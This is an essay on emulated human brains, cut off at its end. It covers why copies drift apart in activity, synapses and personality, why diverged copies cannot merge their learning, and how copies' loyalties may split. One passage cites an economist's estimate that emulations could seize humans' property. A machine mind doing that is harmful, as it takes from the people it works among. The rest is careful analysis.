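# Why copies of an emulated brain drift apart, and why their learning cannot be merged

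## What an emulation copy is, and the argument about its limits

A brain emulation, also called an upload, is a computer model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but philosophers, economists and neuroscientists have spent decades studying what it would take and what would follow. In his book on the consequences, *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy in which emulations, which he calls "ems", do most of the work, because anyone with one trained em and enough hardware can make a million copies of it.

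Copying an emulation would be like copying a file. Each copy would then learn separately, and nobody knows how to combine what two copies have learned in one mind. A million copies of a brilliant researcher might therefore become a million people who each know something the others don't, rather than one mind that knows all of it.

### Snapshots, branch points and clans

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the basic procedure as scanning a brain's structure in fine detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. They distinguish this from simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation*, illustrate the difference with a language model that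 has learned from somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. An emulation would also have to learn the way a brain does, by changing the connections between its model neurons, so a copy's new knowledge would not be stored in a separate file that someone could move.

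The state of a running emulation at any instant consists of which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and what each neuron is doing. A snapshot is a stored record of that state. Loading a snapshot into blank hardware creates a copy, meaning one running instance with its own experience from that moment on. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how a machine could read the state out of one emulated brain and write it into another, creating two minds that are identical for a moment and then diverge as their experiences differ.

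Suppose that at nine on a Monday morning a technician takes a snapshot of an emulated researcher and starts two copies from it. Both remember the same childhood, the same doctorate and the same breakfast. One then spends a year on chemistry and the other a year on statistics. Their branch point is nine o'clock on that Monday, the last moment at which they were identical. The branch point is set by when the snapshot was taken, regardless of when each copy is started. If the technician starts the statistician a month late, the branch point is still that Monday, and she wakes to find that the date is a month later than she expected.

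The chemist and the statistician belong to the same clan, Hanson's word for all the copies descended from one original person. They would differ somewhat even if they had sat through the same lessons all year. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that noise or chaotic dynamics in the brain model could make two emulations behave differently, though each would stay within the range expected of the original.

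"A year" here means a year of subjective time, which is time as the copy experiences it. Faster hardware fits more subjective time into each hour on the clock. According to Hanson (2012) in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, an emulation running at 16 times human speed lives through a year in about 22 days, and one running at 16 million times human speed does so in two seconds. At a thousand times human speed, which he regards as typical for working emulations, the chemist would live through her whole year in just under nine hours. Hanson also expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed. If he is right, a subjective year costs about the same at any speed, so faster hardware would finish the chemist's training sooner but wouldn't make it cheaper.

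Hanson estimates that ems could afford to archive themselves at least every five subjective minutes, which comes to about 105,000 snapshots over the chemist's year. If she wastes the autumn on a hopeless reaction, someone can restart her from a September snapshot. But each snapshot is a complete copy of the chemist at one moment and contains nothing from the statistician's year.

### The technology in late 2026

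The most complete brain models so far are of very small animals, above all the fruit fly, for which researchers have a full connectome (a map of the neurons and the connections between them). In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself and eats. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which appeared two days later, omits the 91% figure and is much more careful. The team had joined a published model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons and roughly 50 million connections, to a published model of its body. A few of the brain model's output neurons set things like turning and forward speed through hand-chosen rules, and separate controllers trained to imitate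 real flies moved the legs. The company says the result does not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour. The more important gap for the question of copies is that this fly doesn't learn. Andregg concedes that the neuron model has no rule for changing connections, so the fly cannot form long-term memories. Two copies could run through entirely different weeks and still have no learning to merge.

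Nobody has emulated a mammal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, containing about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* treats a complete mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, and estimates that correcting the tracing software's mistakes by hand would take around 100,000 person-years with the methods of the time. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing an alternative to hand correction, adapted Wellcome's estimates to put the cost at $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for correction. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now forecasts $100 million and about five years, based on three recent advances in imaging and tracing. Even a finished map would be only one ingredient of an emulation. Human-scale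 models do exist, but they are not copies of anyone. In 2024 a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons at 1/120 of natural speed, with wiring extrapolated from an MRI scan. The "digital twin" that Stanford University announced in November 2026 will be an AI model that learns from brain imaging of roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

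### Emulations as black boxes

There is no emulation to experiment on, so any reasoning about copies has to assume what engineers could do to them. Hanson assumes they could do very little. In his 2012 talk, he asked the audience to treat each emulation as "a big opaque black box" that you either use or don't. Under this assumption, you can't build a new mind from parts of several, cut out the part that does music and use it alone, or merge two copies that have diverged. Hanson keeps the assumption in his book, where emulations can be copied and run at different speeds but not usefully reorganised "beyond a limited set of tweaks".

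The assumption comes from how emulation is supposed to work. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked Hanson why engineers should be able to emulate brains that scientists cannot explain. Hanson compared emulation to moving an old program onto a new computer. Engineers can work out what the program does and rewrite it, or they can write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, which doesn't require understanding the program. For a brain, it would be enough to know how each type of cell processes signals. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap makes nearly the same claim, that an emulation needs a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment. The first emulation might run before anyone can explain why a given patch of cortex is organised as it is.

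So the engineers could record every connection strength in the chemist's brain and still not know which ones store the knowledge of chemistry. If they did know, and could write that knowledge into the statistician's brain, two copies could study for a year and end up as one researcher with two years of learning. A thousand copies could do the same with a thousand subjects. The copies would not need to teach each other, and ending one would lose nothing, since someone could first save what it had learned. Nearly everything people have concluded about the limits of copying depends on this kind of transfer being impossible.

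Hanson does not claim that merging will always be impossible. He treats emulations as black boxes to keep the analysis simple, and only for an early era. When someone at the talk asked whether minds would eventually merge into one great individual, he answered that something like it would probably happen, "but not yet". Extrapolating very roughly from past eras of growth, he suggests that the age of ems might be over in a year or two, which is one or two thousand subjective years at a thousand times human speed. Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations to be an ideal test bed for neuroscience, so emulations would have to remain black boxes throughout that time despite a great deal of research into how they work.

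The phrase "black box" covers both the claim that nobody knows how the brain's higher levels of organisation work and the claim that diverged copies cannot be merged. The second does not follow from the first alone. Emulation is a way of getting a working mind without understanding it, and perhaps some arithmetic on two sets of connection strengths could likewise merge two minds that nobody understands. We need evidence from brains and artificial neural networks to tell whether this would work, because Hanson's assumption doesn't settle it.

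### The argument

The argument about the limits of copying has three premises, and people draw three conclusions from them.

1. Copies drift apart. From the branch point on, each copy has experiences that the other lacks, and their memories and skills, and perhaps their loyalties, come to differ. After a year the chemist and the statistician are two different specialists.
2. Drifted copies cannot be merged. No procedure will turn the chemist and the statistician into one researcher who has both years of learning without having to study.
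3. Teaching is slow. The statistician can still learn chemistry from the chemist, but only as people learn from each other now, by listening, reading and practising.
4. Therefore a population of copies pools its knowledge slowly.
5. Therefore most work goes to task copies, which someone makes for one short job and afterwards ends, archives or retires.
6. Therefore the collective ability of the population has a ceiling, however many copies it contains.

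The fourth statement follows fairly directly. If a clan sends a thousand copies to study a thousand subjects for a year, the copies together have a thousand years of learning, but each has only her own year of it and can learn the rest no faster than it can be taught.

The fifth also depends on cost. Suppose the researcher makes a copy to do an hour's job. If merging worked, she could add the copy's memory of that hour to her own. Without merging, she can pay to keep the copy running as a second researcher almost exactly like herself, or she can end it and lose what it learned. For most jobs, an hour's learning isn't worth much, so she ends the copy. Hanson calls such copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work in an em economy.

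The sixth is the most ambitious, and invented numbers help illustrate it. Hanson expects that within a few subjective centuries, ems will become too inflexible to compete. Suppose a copy can learn for 200 subjective years, and good teaching can convey a year's worth of learning in a tenth of the time it first took. Then no copy can absorb more than 2,000 copy-years of what the others have learned. That limit is the same whether the clan has ten thousand members or ten billion.

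But this limits only what one member can know, whereas statement 6 is about what the whole population can do. The argument therefore also has to assume that the hardest problems require a great deal of knowledge in one mind. Otherwise, the chemist and the statistician could write a paper together, and human science depends on this kind of collaboration.

The conclusions also depend on some premises more than others. Without premise 2, all three lose their support. If only premise 3 is wrong, and copies can teach each other very quickly, statements 4 and 6 become much weaker. Task copies would then look better, because a copy that could teach others in a minute what it had learned in an hour would lose very little by ending.

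## How copies come to differ in memory and skill

Copies drift apart in their neural activity, their connections and their behaviour. At any moment, different neurons are firing in the chemist's brain than in the statistician's, and this would be true even if they had been apart for only a second. Over days and months, the connections between their neurons also come to differ in strength, and some connections appear or vanish in one brain but not the other. The copies also behave differently, since only the chemist can plan a synthesis. The argument about copying depends on behaviour, but most of the evidence from neuroscience concerns activity and connections, which can differ a great deal while behaviour hardly changes.

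### Copies that would never drift

Two copies made from one snapshot of an emulated brain drift apart only if they receive different inputs or different random noise. An emulation is a program, and a program that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs produces the same results. Detailed brain models often also use random numbers to represent molecular noise, but computers generate these from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Two copies started from the same snapshot and seed will therefore stay identical as long as they receive the same inputs at the same moments. They will produce the same work, so the second copy will be useful only as a backup.

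Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, tried something close to this on a model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals). They saved the full state of the running model and resumed it twice from that point with different random seeds. Within 20 milliseconds, the difference between the neurons' voltages in the two runs was more than half of what it would be between unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, no measurable trace of the common starting point remained.

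When the researchers fixed the random numbers, the model became deterministic. Adding a single spike (the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends) to one neuron still made two runs diverge, as did adding a current so weak that it moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds.

Engineers would therefore have to take care to keep two copies identical. Processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which can change the last digit of the result through rounding. In a model as sensitive as this one, that might be enough to separate two copies. Other models are less sensitive. *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) analyses a much simpler network of randomly connected neurons, in which extremely small disturbances die away, but one added spike sends the network onto a course that separates exponentially from the original. Rounding errors would not separate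 two copies of such a network until an error added or removed a spike.

### What one extra spike does

Living brains are sensitive too. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues recorded from neurons in living rats' barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, the fourth round would contain more than 600,000 spikes, though overlap and inhibition must greatly reduce that number. They calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of what the rat is sensing.

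The same thing happens in larger simulations. *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008) describes a model of a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses, with long-range wiring based on a scan of a human brain. Izhikevich and Edelman ran the model without noise or sensory input, then added or removed one spike. On average, the model's overall activity had clearly diverged from its original course after 400 milliseconds, and eventually the activity of every neuron changed. Izhikevich and Edelman said it was not clear how to interpret this.

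Differences in spike timing between copies are probably weak evidence that they differ in memory or skill. Stray spikes occur constantly in everyone's brain without causing noticeable memory loss. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex most likely relies more on average firing rates, which survive this kind of disturbance, than on the exact timing of spikes. Sensory input also makes activity more consistent. When Nolte and colleagues fed signals recorded from a rat's thalamus, which relays touch to the cortex, into their model, a small group of neurons fired at almost the same times in every run, although the network as a whole remained chaotic.

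Some parts of a working cortex also appear to be much less noisy than London's result might suggest. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice feeling things with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes in layer 4 came within brief windows just after a touch, and the responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible. Two copies reading the same page would probably have similar activity in the areas that first receive the image, and much less similar activity elsewhere.

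Differences in activity can have lasting effects because they can change the connections between neurons. At many synapses, the order in which two neurons fire helps determine whether their connection gets stronger or weaker. Izhikevich and Edelman built this rule, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, into their model. If the same two neurons fire in one order in the chemist and in the other order in the statistician, the two copies will store slightly different changes, even during the same lecture.

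### Connections that change on their own

Most neurons in the cortex receive their excitatory signals at dendritic spines, tiny bumps along their branches, and bigger spines generally mean stronger connections. Researchers can follow individual spines in a living mouse for weeks or months. Raman and O'Leary (2021), in *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change*, collected results from many such experiments, including these on adult mice:

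| Brain area | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 40% turnover | 4 days |
| Visual cortex, visually rich surroundings | 15% turnover | 2 days |
| Visual cortex, with drugs suppressing spikes | 7–8% turnover | 2 days |
| Barrel, motor and frontal cortex | 3–5% turnover | 2 weeks |
| Auditory cortex | Over 70% of spines changed size by more than half | 20 days |
| Barrel cortex | About 26% of spines did not last | 18 months |

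Different laboratories made these measurements, so the comparison between areas is rough. The two rows on visual cortex are the most relevant to copies. About half of the turnover there continued when the neurons could not fire, so a lot of this rewiring can't be a record of anything the mouse saw.

Dvorkin and Ziv (2016) tested this in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling* by studying pairs of synapses that one neuron's output fibre makes on the same receiving neuron. Both synapses in a pair have nearly the same history of signals, so they should grow and shrink together if signals alone determine their size. In cultured cortical neurons, 62–64% of the change was independent of this shared history, according to Raman and O'Leary's summary. The result was similar in preserved tissue from an adult mouse, where shared history could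 explain only about a third of the variation in spine volume across 124 such pairs.

*Intrinsic Spine Dynamics Are Critical for Recurrent Network Learning* gives a formula for spontaneous changes in spine volume, based on experiments on slices of hippocampus in which drugs blocked both activity and plasticity. Over one day, a spine of volume *v*, measured in cubic micrometres, typically changes by about 0.2*v* + 0.01. A spine of 0.1 cubic micrometres would typically gain or lose 0.03, or 30% of its volume. *In Vivo Volume Dynamics of Dendritic Spines in the Neocortex* reports that spines in the visual cortex of adult mice fluctuate about as much as those in young hippocampal tissue, though small spines fluctuate less.

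If the designers of an emulation leave out these fluctuations, the copies will drift less, but the emulation may no longer learn as a brain does. The designers could instead apply the same random fluctuation to the same synapse in every copy, so that much of the resulting change would be the same in all of them. The copies would still drift apart because of their different lives.

Raman and O'Leary offer an explanation of how memories survive all this rewiring. They describe a landscape in which each position is one possible setting of all the connection strengths, and height is how badly the network performs. Random changes tend to move the network uphill. Some corrective process, such as replaying old memories, moves it down again, but generally not to where it started, so the network wanders among many settings that work about equally well. In their simulation, it made the fewest errors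 when correction changed the connections more slowly than the random fluctuations did.

If brains work like this, the chemist and the statistician could both remember their shared childhood as well as ever after a year, yet store it in rather different connections. This physical difference matters a great deal for merging.

### Representational drift

Something similar, called representational drift, happens to the neurons that respond to familiar things. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes the best-known experiment, in which Driscoll and colleagues recorded from the parietal cortex of mice running through a T-shaped maze. Although the mice had already learned the task almost perfectly, individual neurons gradually changed which part of the maze they responded to. A decoder (a program that reads information from neural activity) trained on one day's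 data did worse on days further from that day.

Drift also affects the hippocampus, where "place cells" fire when an animal is in a particular spot. *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift* reports that these spots appear, disappear and move even when the surroundings stay the same, although some are extremely stable. There is also a little evidence from humans. *Long-Term Variability in Visual Processing versus Perceptual Stability* (2026) used recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, taken from only one person over six months. The responses to repeated images drifted, but the patterns that distinguished one category of object from another were largely preserved. Magnetic recordings combine the activity of very many neurons, so they could miss a lot of what happens in single cells.

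Some of this drift may have nothing to do with memory. The title of the paper on perceptual sampling indicates that an animal's neural responses to a familiar scene change when it starts to look at the scene differently. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) presents a model in which the connections stay fixed and only the neurons' excitability (how readily each one fires) changes. The model's neurons drop in and out of the response over periods of up to 20 days, and the paper compares this with Driscoll's mice. So if two copies use different neurons for the same thing, a technician can't conclude that their connections differ.

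Drift also seems to be fairly orderly. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) cites earlier findings that drift within a brain region resembles a rotation. On a graph with thousands of axes, one for each neuron's firing rate, the activity at each place in a maze is a point. Rotating the points changes their coordinates but not the distances between them. Two corners of the maze that produced similar firing patterns in January would still produce similar patterns in March, but with different neurons.

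All these experiments compare a brain with its own past, because nobody can start two real brains from the same state. The gap between two copies should be somewhat larger than either copy's distance from the snapshot. If each copy's connections change randomly and independently, the gap is typically about 1.4 times (the square root of two) the distance each has moved. By Christmas, both copies would still recognise their mother, but a list of the neurons that responded to her face at the branch point would be out of date for both.

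### Genetically identical mice

Inbred mice are the closest thing to copies whose lives experimenters can observe. Freund and colleagues (2013) found that genetically identical mice in a shared environment still developed individual differences. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* describes the main result, which is that differences in how widely the mice roamed accounted for 20% of the variation in how many new neurons they grew in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The review leaves open how far the new neurons cause the individual differences.

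Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, added a comparison group. They kept 40 genetically identical female mice in an enriched enclosure for three months and another 40 in standard housing. Enrichment made the mice differ more from one another, but only on some of the measured traits.

*Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* tracked 38 such mice with radio tags for 12 weeks. The differences in how much they roamed grew over that time. Fifteen mice kept roaming about as widely as before, while another fifteen roamed less and less. Such differences can also persist when circumstances change. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* reports an experiment with 18 mice in a habitat called Souris City. Researchers repeatedly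 changed how the mice could get to their drink and what it contained, to see whether each would keep its own behavioural profile. They describe the mice's individual behaviour as markedly consistent over time.

A plausible explanation is that small differences compound. A mouse that explores a little more on the first night will see more of the enclosure and meet more of the other mice, which may make it bolder on the second. Copies in one office could diverge in a similar way. If one happens to take a call from an important client, she may become the person who deals with clients.

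But adult copies would start out much more alike than genetically identical mice, which share no experiences and don't grow exactly the same wiring. At the branch point, the chemist and the statistician share all of their wiring, along with thirty or forty years of habits and opinions. I would expect them to differ less in temperament after three months than the mice did, because their characters are already settled, while the mice were still working out how to live in their enclosure. (Whether adult humans grow many new neurons in the hippocampus is also disputed.) We can infer very little from the mouse experiments about how fast copies would diverge in knowledge, which depends mostly on what each of them studies.

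### The size of a year's learning

The psychologist Thomas Landauer's estimate of how much people remember gives a rough idea of how much useful information two copies would have to exchange. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, used several methods and arrived at around a billion bits for a normal adult. According to Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and short passages of music, and were then tested minutes or days later. Many tests were multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would count. Often a second group took the test without having seen the material, which showed how many answers people could guess. Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying and got about two bits a second, whatever the material.

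At two bits a second for 16 waking hours a day, the chemist would learn 115,200 bits a day, or about 42 million bits a year. That is roughly 5 megabytes, about the size of a phone photo. Merkle quotes estimates of between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses in the brain. If the brain has 100 trillion, the chemist's year of learning comes to one bit for every 2.4 million synapses.

There are good reasons to distrust this number:

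- Merkle thinks it is accurate only to within a factor of ten or so.
- Landauer didn't measure motor skills such as riding a bicycle. Much of what the chemist learns is of this kind, including how to handle glassware and how to tell by eye that a reaction is going wrong.
- The people in these experiments were trying to learn. Most of a waking day isn't like that, so applying their rate to all 16 hours may give too high a figure.
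- People forget. A test after a few days says little about what will be left after a year, and simply multiplying two bits by the number of seconds ignores this. (Landauer's own methods did take account of forgetting.)

The most important objection for copies is that the estimate measures what people can show they remember, not how much their brains have changed. If each of 100 trillion synapses changed by one bit, a list of the changes would take up 12.5 terabytes, more than two million times as much as the 5 megabytes. Most of that list might be noise, given how much synapses fluctuate on their own. Sending 5 megabytes from one copy to another would be trivial, but it would be hard to find them in the terabytes and write them into a brain that has changed in its own way.

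### Whether old minds stop learning

Hanson thinks a copy can't go on learning forever, so more time can't always make up for slow learning. He puts the limit at a few subjective centuries. He reasons that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, lose flexibility as they adjust to particular surroundings. He doesn't expect this to happen early, since he puts an em's peak productivity at a subjective age of 50 or more. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he gave a shorter working life of about one subjective century.

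The claim rests on an analogy with other systems. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson says the same thing happens to software, product designs, species and individual cells. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire had objected that some of the most successful software is very old. The Linux operating system began as a way to run Unix on one type of PC and has become far more flexible over decades of changes. Hanson replied by distinguishing a system's architecture from its content, which people can add to or change without disturbing the rest. In his view, Linux has lasted because its core design still suits the problem, and a problem that needed a different design would force programmers to start again. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because anyone can explain a long-lived system afterwards by saying its architecture must have suited its surroundings.

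Evidence from human ageing partly fits Hanson's claim. As adults get older, they tend to become slower and worse at solving unfamiliar problems, while their vocabulary and general knowledge hold up much longer. But human brains also deteriorate physically as cells die and blood vessels stiffen, and an emulation would not have to reproduce any of that. Researchers can't easily separate the effects of experience from those of damage in human data, and nobody has lived long enough to show what two centuries of experience would do to a healthy brain.

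Expertise can be both durable and narrow. One man practised searching for particular objects on a screen over about 70 sessions. When he tried again 22 years later, he had kept much of his speed, but he was markedly slower with new objects of the same general design. This suggests that an old chemist might remain an excellent chemist without being good at much else, though it doesn't show that she would have trouble learning something new.

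Lack of space is unlikely to be the problem. At 5 megabytes a year, 200 years of learning would come to about a gigabyte, leaving some 12,000 synapses for every bit. Landauer speculated that people can recall facts flexibly because the brain has far more capacity than it needs for storage. If so, a copy with 200 years of learning might find recall harder, because she would have a quarter as much spare capacity per bit as she had at 50. Interference, where storing one thing damages another, could also become a problem long before the space ran out.

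How much this matters depends on how quickly the work changes. Hanson expects the em economy to double about every month, which an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience as close to a century. Our economy doubles about every 15 years. If jobs change in step with the size of the economy, the chemist's profession would change more slowly during her life than a human chemist's does now, and she could do her job well enough even if she were rather inflexible.

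Her clan could also go back to a snapshot from before she became set in her ways. The younger chemist would be as flexible as the original was at that age, but she would have to relearn everything the original had learned since.

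## How copies' loyalties change

Copies of one person can turn against each other even if their values never change. Suppose a technician starts two copies of the researcher from Monday's snapshot and then finds that he has enough hardware to keep only one. At that moment the copies are identical. If they care most about getting the research done, they can settle the matter with a coin toss, since either would do it equally well. But if each cares most about staying alive, each will want the technician to end the other one, because the "I" in "I want to live" means a different person for each copy.

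A conflict of interest like this can begin as soon as the copies branch, before they have drifted apart. Two copies may also come into conflict because they want the same job or the same husband. A change of values takes longer. After ten years the chemist might decide that the clan's research isn't worth doing, while the statistician still believes in it. Keeping copies alike would prevent that disagreement, but it would not prevent a conflict between two copies who both want to live.

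In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that even emulations with perfectly matched values could coordinate poorly. He thinks contracts could provide much of the coordination, because an emulation can agree to the terms of its life before it exists as a separate copy. Before the technician takes the snapshot, the researcher could agree to let a coin toss decide which copy continues, and both copies would remember agreeing. But the loser agreed when she had an even chance of continuing, and after the toss she has no chance.

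Shulman's alternative is to change what the copies want. If the researcher cares equally about both of her future copies, she would do best to make each care about the other as much as about itself, even if she cares only about her own future. Neither copy would then gain by sacrificing the other.

Fresh copies may also cooperate without caring about each other. Suppose two copies can each share or grab. If both share, they get 3 each, and if both grab, they get 1 each. If only one grabs, she gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A selfish copy might share because she expects her double to make the same choice. If she learns that her double has already shared, she loses that reason and gets more by grabbing. A copy who counts her double's loss as her own will still share. Selfish cooperation should weaken as copies drift apart, because each copy's own choice becomes a less reliable predictor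 of the other's.

### Whether the other copy's survival counts as one's own

The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness or continuity, with the right kind of cause, rather than personal identity. In the definitions Shulman quotes, connectedness means particular direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being six, but she is continuous with her six-year-old self if she is strongly connected to herself at 79, and so on, year by year, back to six.

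Someone who accepts this view might not mind much if the technician ended her a minute after the branch point. The other copy has her plans, her affection for the same people, and all her memories except those of the last minute. Shulman compares replacing an emulation with a copy made the night before to waking up with no memory of a night's carousing. If the technician ended the chemist after a year, the loss would be much greater, because nobody would remember her year or carry on the friendships she had made in it.

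Even Parfit's followers could disagree about the minute-old copy, though. Both copies are connected to the researcher who sat for the snapshot, but neither remembers anything that has happened to the other since. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about the teletransporter, a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive, and slightly fewer thought that you die. But Shulman points out that the question covered only a person and her successor, not two copies who exist side by side. It is consistent to think you would survive the teletransporter but would die if someone ended you and kept your double.

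Others believe that a person is one particular body or one unbroken stream of experience. They would call the ending of a copy death, however similar the surviving copy was. Some of them might still accept it, as a soldier may accept death for her country. Shulman suggests that such a soldier might be willing to die a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects.

Two people with equally stable values could produce very different clans. According to the chapter summaries of Hanson's book, it isn't clear whether em identity degrades gradually or in jumps as copies become more different. On Parfit's view, at least the connectedness would be a matter of degree.

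### How stable adult personalities and opinions are

Hanson told Horgan that ems would have mostly the same range of desires as humans, because they would inherit those desires from the same evolved brain. If so, long-term studies of people are the best available evidence of how fast copies' values would change. These studies usually report a correlation between two measurements of the same group. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept the same position relative to the others, and 0 means that the first measurement does not help predict the second.

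*The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined the results of 152 such studies. Over an interval of about seven years, the correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 around age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. If Hanson is right about the age at which ems do their best work, most ems would be in this last, most stable group, or older.

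Some of the shortfall from 1 is measurement error, since people's answers vary from day to day. James Conley tried to remove this error in *The Hierarchy of Consistency* (1984). He estimated that stability per year is about 0.98 for extraversion and neuroticism, and about 0.94 for people's opinions of themselves, such as self-esteem.

Political opinions look much less stable, but much of the apparent change is noise too. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used repeated interviews with the same Americans between 1956 and 1960. Answers given two years apart correlated at about 0.7 for party loyalty, but mostly at between 0.3 and 0.5 for particular policies. On one policy question, the correlation over four years was about as high as over two, when it should have been lower if people had been steadily changing their minds. Converse concluded that many of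 them had no real opinion and were answering almost at random. Two fresh copies might likewise give different answers to a question about housing policy without disagreeing about anything they care about.

### A day, a year and thirty years

Conley's figure for personality, a stability of 0.98 per year, allows a rough calculation of how similar two copies remain. If a thousand different people each had two copies, and each person's copies changed independently, the correlation between copies would be the square of each copy's correlation with the snapshot. To make the result easier to picture, the last column treats personality as if it were men's height, which has a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres.

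| Time apart | Correlation with snapshot | Correlation between copies | Typical gap, as height |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 1 mm |
| One year | 0.98 | 0.96 | 2 cm |
| Thirty years | 0.55 | 0.30 | 8 cm |
| Two strangers | – | 0 | 10 cm |

After a day apart, any quarrel between copies is almost certainly about interests, not values. After a year, their characters should still be very similar, though one may have changed her mind about something important. After thirty years, they would be nearly as different as strangers, according to the calculation.

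The thirty-year figure is probably too pessimistic. Psychiatric Times describes identical twins as more alike than any other pairs of people on every measured trait, and their personality scores typically correlate at somewhat under 0.5. Copies would have the same inborn temperament plus decades of shared life, so they would probably end up at least as alike as twins. Their shared temperament probably keeps pulling them back towards similar habits, whereas the calculation wrongly assumes that every change is independent and permanent.

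Correlations also don't show changes that happen to everyone. Hanson expects older ems to lie less, trust more and form stronger attachments. If both copies change equally in these ways, they will stay alike while moving away from the snapshot. They might then still agree with each other but no longer with the clan's founder.

The biggest weakness of these studies is that none of them measured loyalty. Loyalty can change while personality stays the same, as when an extravert changes employers and remains an extravert. The participants had also never met copies of themselves or faced a decision about which copy to keep.

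The faster ems run, the sooner even slow changes in them matter to anyone outside. At a thousand times human speed, thirty subjective years take 11 days. The economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar point about ems' loyalty to humans in a review on Econlib. He calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' property, the chance would be around 40% per human year, because so many generations would pass.

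### How jobs and groups change people

People can change sides much faster than they change personality. In *The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants* (1956), Seymour Lieberman described a survey of workers in a unionised factory. Over the following months, 23 of them became foremen and 35 became union stewards. When he questioned them again, the new foremen had become more favourable to management and the new stewards more favourable to the union, though the stewards had changed less. Some of the foremen later returned to the shop floor because of a recession, and their attitudes mostly reverted.

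Workers aren't promoted at random, so the future foremen may already have been changing. The Vietnam draft lottery avoids this problem because it set young men's risk of conscription by drawing birthdays at random. Erikson and Stoker (2011), in *Caught in the Draft*, found that men whose numbers put them at high risk became more opposed to the war and more liberal in general, and that some of the difference remained decades later.

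The draft lottery closely resembles the case of the two copies, because chance gave similar people different interests and their political views shifted to match. If a clan makes the chemist a manager and the statistician a union representative, they could be on opposite sides within a year. Lieberman's study of foremen suggests swapping their jobs might reverse some of this change, but the draft study suggests some of it would last.

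Hanson expects ems to become attached to their teams. Whole teams would often be copied together, and he thinks newly copied teams would quickly develop their own cultures. The abstract of his chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) describes ems as basing their identity more on membership of a particular team than on their individual personalities. A copy might therefore keep all the values of her snapshot and be just as loyal, but to colleagues whom the rest of her clan has never met.

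In another post, *Help Me Imagine*, Hanson considers how copied groups might deal with each other. Some might refuse to hear anything about the others. Others might deliberately stay similar, even watching the same films at the same time, so that what happened to one group would be a better guide for the rest. Staying similar would slow drift, but the clan would gain less from sending its members to learn different things.

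### Why clans might trust each other

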